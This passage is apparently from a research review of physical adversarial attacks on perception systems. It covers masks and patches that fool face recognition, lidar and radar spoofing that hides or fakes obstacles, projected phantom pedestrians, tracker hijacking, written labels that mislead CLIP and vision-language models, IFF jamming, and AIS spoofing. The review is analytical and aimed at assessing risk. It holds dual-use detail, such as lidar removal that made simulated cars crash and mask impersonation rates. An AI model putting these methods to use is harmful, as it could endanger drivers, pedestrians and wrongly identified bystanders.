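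Several newer attacks focus on avoiding recognition without knowledge of the system. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displayed computed patterns on a smartphone screen to stop a commercial camera from recognising the user. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) created a printed patch without access to the model's internals, and the patch also fooled a second model.

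An attacker can also interfere with the camera without altering the face. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used radio interference to add faint coloured stripes to images from an unmodified phone camera, and tested seven matchers on 50 faces. The software missed up to 100% of genuine matches. However, the equipment had to be within about 3 centimetres of the phone, and the study measured missed matches, not matches with the wrong person.

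### Wearing someone else's face

Impersonation has become much more reliable since the eyeglass frames, mainly because attackers now copy the shape of a face as well as its colours. The 2023 study that gave the similarity formula used skin-coloured 3D-printed pieces that cover the eyes and nose. Its program searched only among plausible face shapes and colours instead of changing every point freely, which the researchers say is why the pieces worked well on unfamiliar models. In digital tests, pieces computed using ArcFace fooled one commercial service 87% of the time, compared with 36.25% for the best flat patch over the same area.

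They then printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and target. On three commercial services, wearing the pieces raised the average similarity score between attacker and target from 22 to 82, from 9 to 84 and from 24 to 75 out of 100. Four commercial anti-spoofing services, which check whether a face is real, each passed 41 to 48 of the 50 faces.

The results on complete products were weaker. The researchers tested two phones and two automated surveillance or access systems, which combine several sensors with a matcher and anti-spoofing. The attackers didn't know how the devices worked. One device accepted 23 of 50 attackers, and the other three accepted 6, 7 and 3 out of 10, for a total of 39 of 80 attempts.

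Full replica masks need no computed pattern. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, enrolled volunteers on phones and tablets from four manufacturers, then had another person wear a realistic mask of the volunteer's face. Over 30 attempts per device, the masks succeeded 36.67% to 83.33% of the time depending on the manufacturer, and 64.17% on average. Flat photographs and screens unlocked none of the devices. Each mask cost about $2,000, and the researchers point out that an attacker can reconstruct a face from pictures on social media. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) used nylon masks printed with a face, bought from a seller on Etsy.

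A replica mask works because the network, as designed, places a copy of the target's face near the target's photograph in the embedding space. Training the network to resist adversarial patterns would therefore not help. The system needs some other way to tell living skin from silicone.

### A reflection that matched a third person

In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka placed a sheet of glass between a camera and a face so that the reflection of a second face appeared on top of the first. They made videos for 100 people and ran 8,482 frames through five open-source face matchers. Both the attacker's face and the reflected one were photographs on screens, not live people.

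For each frame, they recorded whether a matcher accepted it as the original person, the person in the reflection, or an uninvolved third person. With the threshold set for a 1% false match rate, ArcFace accepted 13.67% of frames as someone other than the original person. It accepted 13.46% of all frames as a third person and none as the person in the reflection. With the threshold set for a 5% false match rate, it accepted 25.34% of frames as a third person and 6.73% as the person in the reflection.

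The mixture of two faces apparently left the cone around the original person and landed in whichever cone was nearby. By contrast, two newer matchers, AdaFace and buffalo_l, never matched the third person and accepted the reflected person in 5.52% and 7.26% of frames at the 1% setting. Another, MagFace, accepted almost no frames as either the reflected person or a third person.

We can't learn much about a real watch list from settings this loose. At a 1% false match rate, the matcher wrongly accepts one in a hundred comparisons between different people, so when it compares a face with 100 people, someone else will often pass the threshold by chance. The reflection may then only have to keep the original person from ranking first.

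The claim that the attack also evades anti-spoofing software is weaker still. Three such programs accepted most of the frames with reflections as live faces, but they also accepted about 90% to 95% of the frames without reflections. Those frames were photographs of a laptop screen, which anti-spoofing software is supposed to reject.

### Faces and patterns on clothes

The simplest way to carry another person's face is to print it on a T-shirt. Ibsen and colleagues tested 100 shirts, each with a computer-generated face, in 1,608 presentations by eight wearers. When the wearers stood normally, all three face detectors found both the real and printed faces every time. When the wearers covered their faces, the detectors found the printed face 99.17% of the time on average and the real one 7.63% of the time. In earlier work that this study builds on, two face recognition systems accepted about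 99% of the printed faces as the person shown.

The paper proposes a simple check that compares the height of the detected face with the top of the detected body, since a face on someone's chest is too low. On the paper's data, this perfectly separated faces on shirts from real faces, but it assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable at a border gate but not in a station.

A station camera also looks up every face it finds, so a person wearing a printed face there wouldn't need to cover their own. A shirt with a wanted man's photograph on it could in principle raise an alert wherever it went, whether or not the wearer knew who the man was. The print doesn't have to be computed for a particular wearer. Ibsen and colleagues had a gate in mind, so it is unknown how often this would work in a crowd. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related scarf by the design group Hyphen-Labs,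 printed with about 1,200 face-like shapes to overwhelm a camera with potential matches.

Cameras often catch people from behind, or from too far away for face recognition. Person re-identification instead matches clothing and body shape, so that an operator can pick someone out in one camera's footage and look for them in another's. The software typically ranks stored images by their similarity to the picture the operator selected, so an attacker tries to appear near the top or the bottom of that list. Clothing strongly affects the ranking, so a stranger who happens to wear a similar coat can be a false match.

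The *advPattern* project (2019) used patterns on clothes to attack re-identification, and tested both evading a search and being taken for someone else. When the second attack works, an operator searching for the impersonated person finds the wearer and may conclude that this person was somewhere he never went.

### Who gets stopped

An attacker who impersonates someone to get through a door or unlock a phone gains access and harms the owner of the building or account. With a live watch list, an attacker who impersonates a wanted person mostly gets themselves stopped, because guards stop whoever is in front of the camera. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker might still do this to make cameras in distant places report the same person at once and confuse the police. To get an innocent passer-by stopped, someone would have to make that passer-by match a person on the list.

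Searches after a crime are more dangerous for the person impersonated. If a robber wears frames that match a particular stranger's photograph, the police get the stranger's name and may arrest someone who was never near the scene. Dodging alone could have a similar effect, because it can push strangers above the robber in the list of candidates. Nguyen and colleagues mention the artist Leo Selvaggio, who sells a $200 mask of his own face so that other people can wear it past surveillance cameras. Unlike Selvaggio, a stranger whose photograph an attacker picks has not agreed to be impersonated.

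None of the experiments above made an unwitting person match a watch-list entry. The wearers were volunteers or the researchers themselves, and in *Ghost Attack* the faces were images on screens. The third person in that study comes closest to an uninvolved victim, but the researchers didn't choose who that person would be.

Deliberately making a bystander pass for someone else with a computed pattern looks hard. Komkov and Petiushko, who put their pattern on a hat, needed three photographs of each wearer, two of them in the hat, and a bystander would have to wear the finished item in the right position. Handing out shirts printed with a face avoids those difficulties, but a guard who looked at the picture would notice the trick.

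Police have arrested innocent people after false matches that involved no attack. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over the theft of watches from a shop, after software matched his driving licence photograph with a still from security video. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after a false match. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Prosecutors dropped all three cases. In each one, police had used software to identify an unknown face, and an impersonator could do the most harm to someone else in this kind of search.

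Chen and colleagues report that a bank robber in the United States wore a realistic mask in 2010 and passed for another person, which led police to arrest an innocent man. They don't say that face recognition software was involved.

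## Can false targets be created through sensors, trackers and identification signals?

An attacker with a laser, a radio transmitter or a projector can stay at the roadside, whereas someone wearing a mask has to stand in front of the camera. The attacker changes the signals a system uses to locate, track or identify people and objects.

### Lidar

Lidar, the laser sensor on most robotaxis, fires short infrared pulses and times their reflections. A reflection that arrives after a time $\Delta t$ comes from an object at distance

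$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Each reflection gives one point, and together the points form a point cloud, in which a detector looks for objects. An attacker who fires pulses of the same wavelength at the sensor can replace a real reflection with a false one. If the false pulse arrives a tenth of a microsecond late, the point moves 15 metres away. Carefully timed pulses can arrange points into the shape of an object that isn't there, which researchers call injection. Pulses that scatter the points of a real object can make it vanish, which they call removal.

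Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a driving system detect a false obstacle about 5 metres ahead of a car. They reproduced an earlier laser attack on the VLP-16, a common lidar, and tested various shapes, including a wall, on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo never reported an obstacle. The laser affected only 8 degrees of the horizontal view, too little to imitate a nearby car.

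They then used full knowledge of Apollo's detector to compute where a small number of points would most mislead it, much as other attackers compute a printed patch. An ordinary optimiser succeeded 30% of the time on average, and adding a broad search over starting positions raised this to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a junction.

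Better equipment later made the computation unnecessary. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's data, enough to form the shape of a car or a person directly. They measured detector errors only with a false car, so we don't know how often a detector would classify the false person as a person.

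They also tested newer lidars, on which injection mostly failed. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random or fire pairs of pulses with a recognisable gap, mainly to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other. An attacker who can't predict the next pulse can't choose where a false point will appear. Of the seven models in their injection measurements, only the VLP-16, which dates from 2016, let them draw a chosen shape.

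Hiding a real object from lidar takes much less precision than creating a false one. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at a lidar faster than it fired its own, so that random false distances replaced the real ones. In an outdoor test, this hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. They also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at 18 metres or more, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of three lidars, one of them a newer model with random timing. It never crashed with a fourth lidar, which uses paired pulses.

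*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that largely overcomes the paired pulses. It removed at least 96% of the points in a sector 20 degrees wide, but it requires some knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction. The researchers also built a device that finds and follows a moving car's lidar from 110 metres away. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, their earlier removal method succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. They also injected at least 1,000 false points at that speed, but only on older lidars.

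Sato and colleagues also attacked a car controlled by open-source driving software, and the car crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. They ran the removal tests on this vehicle at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The high-speed tests were therefore separate from the tests in which software controlled the car.

Removal can also hide a person whom the system should protect. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), an attack on a prototype lidar made a pedestrian 40 metres away disappear from its data. Checking the strength and timing of each pulse saved 73% of the points, but the researchers did this afterwards on recorded data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work that found existing countermeasures don't reliably prevent missed pedestrians.

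Some attackers may be able to use mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors that redirect the lidar's own pulses can make objects appear or disappear in its data.

### A trade-off between the two errors

Whether a false object fools a car depends heavily on its detector's training data. Sato and Hayakawa's team tested five versions of one detector design, PointPillars, each trained on different data. They simulated injecting a false car, first with the VLP-16's predictable timing and then with the random timing of five newer lidars.

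| Training data | Success with predictable timing | Average success with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Baidu Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The nuScenes and Lyft versions reported a car even when only 10 of its points remained. That sensitivity helps a detector find a car that is mostly hidden behind something else, but it can also make the detector mistake a scattering of false points for a car. The Waymo and Apollo versions were harder to fool with false points but much more likely to miss a real car under a removal attack. The injection test was lenient because it counted any overlap between the reported box and the false car as a success.

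In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on recorded drives and found the same trade-off across nine newer detectors. Detectors that ranked higher on resistance to injection tended to rank lower on resistance to removal, and one ranking accounts for 87% of the variation in the other ($R^2$ = 0.87). Detectors that score better on ordinary benchmarks tended to withstand removal better but report more false vehicles.

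*ATLAS* traces the weakness to a common training method, in which engineers paste scans of objects from a library into other scenes to give the detector more examples. An injected vehicle resembles one of these pasted objects. However, the false vehicles in *ATLAS* are replays of complete recorded scans, and Sato and Hayakawa's team could draw such a precise shape only on the VLP-16. *ATLAS* therefore shows how detectors would respond to a precise attacker, and may overstate the danger to cars with newer lidars.

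### Radar

Car radars measure distance with radio waves. The usual type sends a series of chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference $f$ gives the distance:

$$d = \frac{f\,c}{2S}$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. The radar also calculates speed from small shifts between successive chirps. It then detects echoes that stand out, usually by comparing each one with the average signal strength nearby.

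*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that can add, remove or move objects in what a radar detects. To add an object, it copies the radar's chirps with a small delay, as if they had bounced off something. To remove one, it adds interference around the real echo, which raises the average signal level there so that the echo no longer stands out. Doing both at once makes the object appear to move. The device measures the radar's settings from a few frames of its signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance.

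In one roadside test, a real car drove away from the radar at about 9 metres per second. When the attack started, the radar stopped detecting the car and reported one approaching instead. Over 100 trials, the prototype put 90% of its false objects within 9.67 metres of the intended distance and within 1.8 metres per second of the intended speed. These errors are large for driving, but the equipment was cheap, could distinguish distances only to about 6 metres, and operated at 1.5 GHz rather than the 76 to 81 GHz that car radars use. In the researchers' simulations of real car radars, 90% of false objects landed within 1.09 metres. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) had already created false moving objects on automotive radars in the frequency band they actually use.

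Random timing affected radar much as it affected lidar. Hunt and colleagues added a random offset, mostly under 3 microseconds, to the start time of each of the victim radar's frames. An offset of one microsecond would put a false object about 150 metres from its intended place, so the attacker lost control over the false objects. The attacker could still hide the real car by spreading interference over a wide range of distances and speeds.

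Aircraft and satellites also use radar to make images of the ground and sea for military and civilian observers. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) digitally dimmed parts of ships in such images. The detector's miss rate rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. Weakening real echoes can therefore also cause false detections. Despite the title, the researchers ran only digital tests and left building the matching radio interference to others.

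### Projected people and blurred images

A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so a system that relies on one can mistake a picture of a person for a real person. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected images onto roads and other surfaces in front of a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye driver-assistance camera. The Tesla treated a projected figure as a person and slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour. The researchers also fooled the Tesla with a stop sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds in a video advertisement on a roadside screen. An image shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye camera.

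This experiment comes closer than most to creating a false person, because it used a commercial car on a road and required no knowledge of the detector. The attacker leaves nothing behind once the projector is off. However, the car only slowed down, and the software tested was from 2020.

An attacker can also make a false object appear to one car and not others. The printed patch in *TPatch* has no effect until the attacker plays a sound that disturbs the camera's motion sensors. The camera's stabilisation system then responds to movement that isn't happening, which blurs the image and activates the patch. A test drive past the patch without the sound would therefore find nothing wrong. In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for creating one.

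With access to the hardware, an attacker can change the image after the camera has taken it. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small computer on the cable between a USB camera and a detector. Their program adds a pattern to every frame, computed to raise or lower a total score that combines the detector's confidence in each box with its class probabilities. Raising the score makes the detector report many false objects, and lowering it makes the detector miss real ones. The two attacks differ only in the direction of the change, so for an attacker with this much access, hiding real objects is not obviously easier than creating false ones.

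### Moving a track from one person to another

A tracking error can persist after the attack that caused it has ended. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that erases the detection box around an object and creates another slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to treat it as the same object. The tracker registers the shift as sideways movement and predicts the object's next position accordingly. When the attack stops, the real object is too far from the predicted position to match, so it gets a new ID. The old track continues in the wrong direction until the tracker deletes it.

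In digital tests on recorded driving videos, creating a false box in the right place worked nearly every time, with an average of three frames attacked, while attacks that only hid the object from the detector worked at most 25% of the time.

Single-object trackers follow one target, usually chosen by an operator, by searching each new frame for something similar. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, used simulation to design posters that attract such trackers, and also tested them in the physical world. When the target walks past a poster, the tracker locks onto the poster and stays there while the target leaves. Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, used projected light to pull the tracker's box away from its target. Across digital and physical tests, the attack succeeded 92% of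 the time, in 0.3 to 3 seconds on average.

These physical attacks mostly let the target escape. The person-to-person transfer by Wang and colleagues endangers bystanders more directly. Dela Cruz and colleagues distinguish a missed detection, which may suppress an alarm, from a corrupted track, which may last a long time under a false identity. The difference matters when a person approves a target once and software then follows it. If the track moves to someone else, the software treats that person as approved, although nobody has judged them to be a target.

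### Words as labels

The car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on its side fooled a drone because the drone's software could read text. Researchers had noticed this weakness several years earlier. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the apple correctly without the note, but with the note it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

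CLIP learned from pictures and their captions. Writing in a picture often describes what the picture shows, so it is useful evidence, but CLIP has no reliable way to tell whether somebody put it there to mislead. The larger vision-language models that drones and robots now use have the same problem. *SceneTAP* (2025) used a language model to choose misleading text that suits its surroundings, such as words on a sign where people would expect one. The text still misled models when the researchers made it physically and photographed the result.

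An attacker can write the name of a target on something instead of searching for a pattern that a network mistakes for that target. This makes it much easier to cause a chosen error, and the label can be put on a real person or vehicle rather than an empty patch of road. The same method can also disguise a target, since a military vehicle could carry the name of a delivery firm. People have long painted false markings on vehicles, and these can fool human observers too, but a person may notice that the writing doesn't fit the vehicle.

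### Identification friend or foe

Armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar or missile battery sends a coded question and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing one doesn't prove that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or off, its code may be out of date, the aircraft's body may block its antenna, or several replies may overlap. Civilian aircraft also carry transponders, but not the secret codes that military systems rely on.

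Crews also have reason to switch off the transponder that protects them from friendly fire, because an enemy can use its replies to locate them. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos that triggered replies from German aircraft and used them to find the sender.

In an invented example, 200 aircraft are in an area: 180 friendly, 10 civilian and 10 hostile. If 5% of the friendly transponders fail to answer, 9 friendly aircraft are silent, along with all the civilian and hostile ones. Only 10 of the 29 silent aircraft, or 34%, are hostile. If an enemy then jams the signals so that half the friendly aircraft can't answer, 110 aircraft are silent and only 9% of them are hostile. Silence is now much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but a battery that treats it as a reason to fire has 90 friendly targets instead of 9.

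With identification signals, it is easier to make a friendly aircraft look hostile than to disguise a hostile one as friendly. A hostile aircraft needs to send a valid coded reply to pass as friendly, and modern encryption makes the codes difficult to steal or copy. To make a friendly aircraft look suspicious, an attacker only needs to block its replies. Missing replies have contributed to friendly-fire incidents even without jamming.

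### False ships and aircraft

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and civilian aircraft do so through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Both systems are designed to prevent collisions by letting anyone nearby receive the messages, but neither verifies who sent them. *A Security Evaluation of AIS* (Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit, 2014) showed that an attacker could invent a ship or alter the details of a real one. *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)* (Costin and Francillon, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about ADS-B.

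Someone has faked the tracked positions of real, crewed warships. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen about two nautical miles from the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studies ship-tracking data, found false tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels. In a tense area, such a track could be taken as a provocation.

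An attacker can also send a ship false satellite navigation signals, so that its own equipment reports the wrong position. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, calls GPS spoofing more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing. A crew can hide from AIS or ADS-B simply by turning the transmitter off. The missing broadcast may attract attention, but a false one can direct that attention to a particular place or ship.

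### Phones and SIM cards

A phone can also serve as an identity signal, and a wrong match can get someone killed. In February 2014, Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept that the US military and the National Security Agency (NSA) located drone strike targets by tracking their phones and SIM cards. Their main source was an unnamed former drone operator who had worked with the military's Joint Special Operations Command, and they also used documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

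According to the operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to them. Some people who didn't know they were being tracked lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Taliban leaders who did know handed out SIM cards at random among their fighters, and people at meetings sometimes put their cards in a bag, mixed them up and each took a different one. The operator said that strikes had killed innocent people because they relied on this tracking method. A spokesperson for the National Security Council replied that the government did not rely on a single piece of information.

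The report doesn't include a count of people killed because of a swapped card, and much of it rests on one man's account. But the mechanism is easy to understand. The system can locate a card very accurately while the link between the card and its owner is out of date, so better location makes a strike on the wrong person more precise. Unlike most attacks on cameras, passing on a card both hides the real target and creates a false one. The person who receives it may not know that it makes them a target, and someone who lends a phone to a relative may not mean to deceive anyone.

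### Access and direction

These methods differ in what an attacker needs and in which error is easier to cause.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Easier error |
|---|---|---|
| Newer lidar | A laser aimed at the sensor | Missing a real object |
| Radar with random timing | A transmitter within range | Missing a real object |
| Projected image | A projector, or control of a screen the camera can see | Reporting a false object |
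| Tracker | Usually a model to compute the attack on, and a brief change in the scene | Following the wrong object |
| Written label | A sign, and usually the chance to query a similar model | Either |
| IFF | A jammer, or the secret codes to pass as a friend | Failing to recognise a friend |
| AIS and ADS-B | A radio transmitter, or none to disappear | Either |
| Phone tracking | A SIM card | Both at once |

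Adding noise to lidar or radar is easy, but creating a convincing false object requires the right signal at the right moment. Randomizing the sensor's timing removes the attacker's control but not the noise, so it protects better against false objects than against missing ones. A driving system that receives no usable echo may treat the road as clear. Jamming identification friend or foe (IFF) signals also removes information, but there the main danger is a false enemy, because an air-defence crew that receives no reply may conclude that the aircraft is hostile.

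An attacker who can only block or scramble a signal can still cause false targets if the deployer's rule treats a missing signal as suspicious. Crude attackers can therefore do more than the research on precise false objects might suggest. Changing the rule would remove this opportunity even if the jamming continued.

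## What has been shown outside the laboratory?

Jamming a transponder works on equipment in use, but most research on adversarial patterns stops well short of testing on such equipment. Researchers may paste a pattern into an image file, photograph a printed copy, test it outdoors, or try it on a commercial product. Use by an actual enemy is a further step beyond all of these tests. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that many papers on patches measure success mainly on digital images, and that their real-world tests are usually limited and qualitative.

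### Real tanks, digital pattern

The Dutch research organisation TNO tested an attack on footage of military vehicles (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). The recordings showed nine vehicles, including a tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. The researchers computed one faint pattern from thermal footage at 1,500 metres and laid it over every frame. At the other distances, the detector's mean average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. A pattern computed on two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven.

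The vehicles were real, but a program added the pattern to the whole frame after the camera had recorded it, so an attacker would need access to the camera or its output. The 100% reduction at 4,500 metres means little because the detector barely worked at that distance before the attack (0.10). Patterns also didn't work well across different types of camera. One computed for visible light reduced precision on thermal footage by only 7% in daytime and 2% at night.

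In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note for the US Army's engineers, Yu and Chopra (2022) used a smartphone to photograph 1/35 scale plastic models of two armoured vehicles. Both studies tried to make real vehicles harder to recognise, not to create false ones.

### RAND's drone tests

RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the US military, studied whether an enemy could use such attacks in a war. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which US forces are searching for one valuable enemy asset. They have more data than people can review, so software searches aerial photographs, synthetic aperture radar images (built up from radar echoes) and intercepted communications. Another program combines the results, and people check its output. The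 enemy can hide the asset or use decoys to overwhelm the people checking.

In one test of hiding from aerial cameras, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors being tested. In digital tests the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. In the real footage they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

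The results for the other two sensors, radar and audio, suggest that an enemy would have little reason to use adversarial methods against them. In a simulation, radar reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. A computed change to voice recordings lowered the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 70%, while reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the original papers showed cherry-picked examples.

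One study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This seems reasonable for the patches it tested, but it used one vehicle and a method from 2019, and Cheng and colleagues have since designed patterns specifically for long range.

The study examined only hiding, so its conclusion does not cover false targets. It left deception, in which an enemy causes false positives, for future work, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

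Some of Zhang and colleagues' reassuring arguments about hidden vehicles reverse for false targets. They calculate that if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector would still find it about once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, which is enough to track it. By the same arithmetic, a pattern that created a false vehicle in 1% of frames would also produce one about every 3.3 seconds. Both calculations assume that errors in different frames are independent, and a good tracker would ignore many isolated detections. Zhang and colleagues also recommend running detectors at several image scales, since a patch is unlikely to fool all of them. But if the system reports anything that any one detector finds, a pattern can create a false target by fooling just one.

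In drone test footage from 100 feet, patches accidentally created something close to a false target by making two of the detectors detect the Jeep as two separate objects.

A false alarm draws attention, so the deployer can discover the trick and retrain the detector, while a successful hiding attack may go unnoticed. This advantage for the defender does little to help the first person the system mistakes for a target.

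### Losses between the file and the field

Studies from 2026 measure more carefully how much these attacks weaken outdoors. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in film printed with adversarial camouflage and compared the results with those from a simulation and a scale model. The table gives the share of vehicles each detector missed, first without the camouflage and then with it.

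| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

The camouflage raised the miss rate by 31 to 50 percentage points in simulation but by only 2.5 to 13 points on the real car. Printing and daylight don't account for all of that difference, because the researchers had computed the pattern against an older detector and for a different car, then stretched it to fit the Peugeot. They also photographed the car with and without the film about a week apart. The scale model is a poor guide to the real car, since YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often when it was camouflaged.

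The camouflage worked better from above, where a camera captures mostly roof and few wheels or windows. In 26 drone photographs, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle and a mobile phone, among other things. Labels like these would not draw fire, but the results show that a pattern meant to hide a vehicle can also cause detectors to give it an unintended label.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the design that worked best in digital tests did not work best outdoors. In the digital tests, strips placed around a car lowered the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for a patch on the roof. Woo and Lee then printed both designs and filmed them from about 40 metres up. In direct sun, the roof patch reduced confidence to between 25% and 29% of its normal level,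 while the strips reduced it to between 43% and 75%. The roof patch was less reliable when filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, and in one sunny test confidence stayed at 75% of normal.

An attack can also look stronger than it is because any object stuck on a car makes the car harder to recognise. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared every decal with a control of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against detectors came simply from having an object on the car. After they subtracted the control's effect, the decals raised the attack success rate against detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points in simulation. The gains were sometimes larger against models that label every pixel. A physical test with printed decals found no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the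 12.1% success rate from simulation.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still had high success rates after printing and in real scenes. By contrast, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a printed patch fooled a detector but weakened quickly with distance. The detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres.

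These studies measure hiding from detectors, so they don't show how much less effective a false target would be outside the laboratory. The loss may be smaller, because hiding patterns often depend on fine detail that a distant camera can't resolve, whereas a picture or model that looks like a vehicle doesn't need that detail. Haze and blur also affect a decoy as they would a real vehicle, and the detector learned to recognise real vehicles under those conditions.

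### Cars on sale

Commercial products are harder to test because researchers can't see inside them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial car's perception system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four popular 2023 and 2024 car models. They reproduced three published attacks, including those from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and *Seeing isn't Believing*, and computed each using two public detectors.

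Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when their attacks were transferred from one model to another.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may explain much of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even if the researchers then covered it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past. As in the earlier example with sets of five frames, a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ moments when the car could memorise a sign, and an attack works at each with probability $x$, then

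$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and creating about 97%. The researchers applied this reasoning to measured results for the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing*. They estimated a 45.1% chance of hiding a stop sign for the whole approach and an 87.6% chance of creating a false one when the attacker knew how the detector worked. Against unfamiliar detectors, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

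The formulas treat the moments as independent, which exaggerates the gap, as with the frames in the earlier example. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on actual cars, so they calculated the advantage of false signs rather than measuring it. Their explanation also doesn't account for the results from the two cars that recognised stop signs. The attacks fooled the car that remembered signs, but the car without that memory resisted every attack, so something else must have protected it.

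For false people, the best evidence from a commercial product is still the Tesla that slowed down for a projected figure.

### Stripes and decoys in Ukraine

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with bold stripes. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that experts think the stripes are meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones, which were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* compares the paint with the "dazzle" patterns on warships, which made it hard for observers to judge a ship's course and speed.

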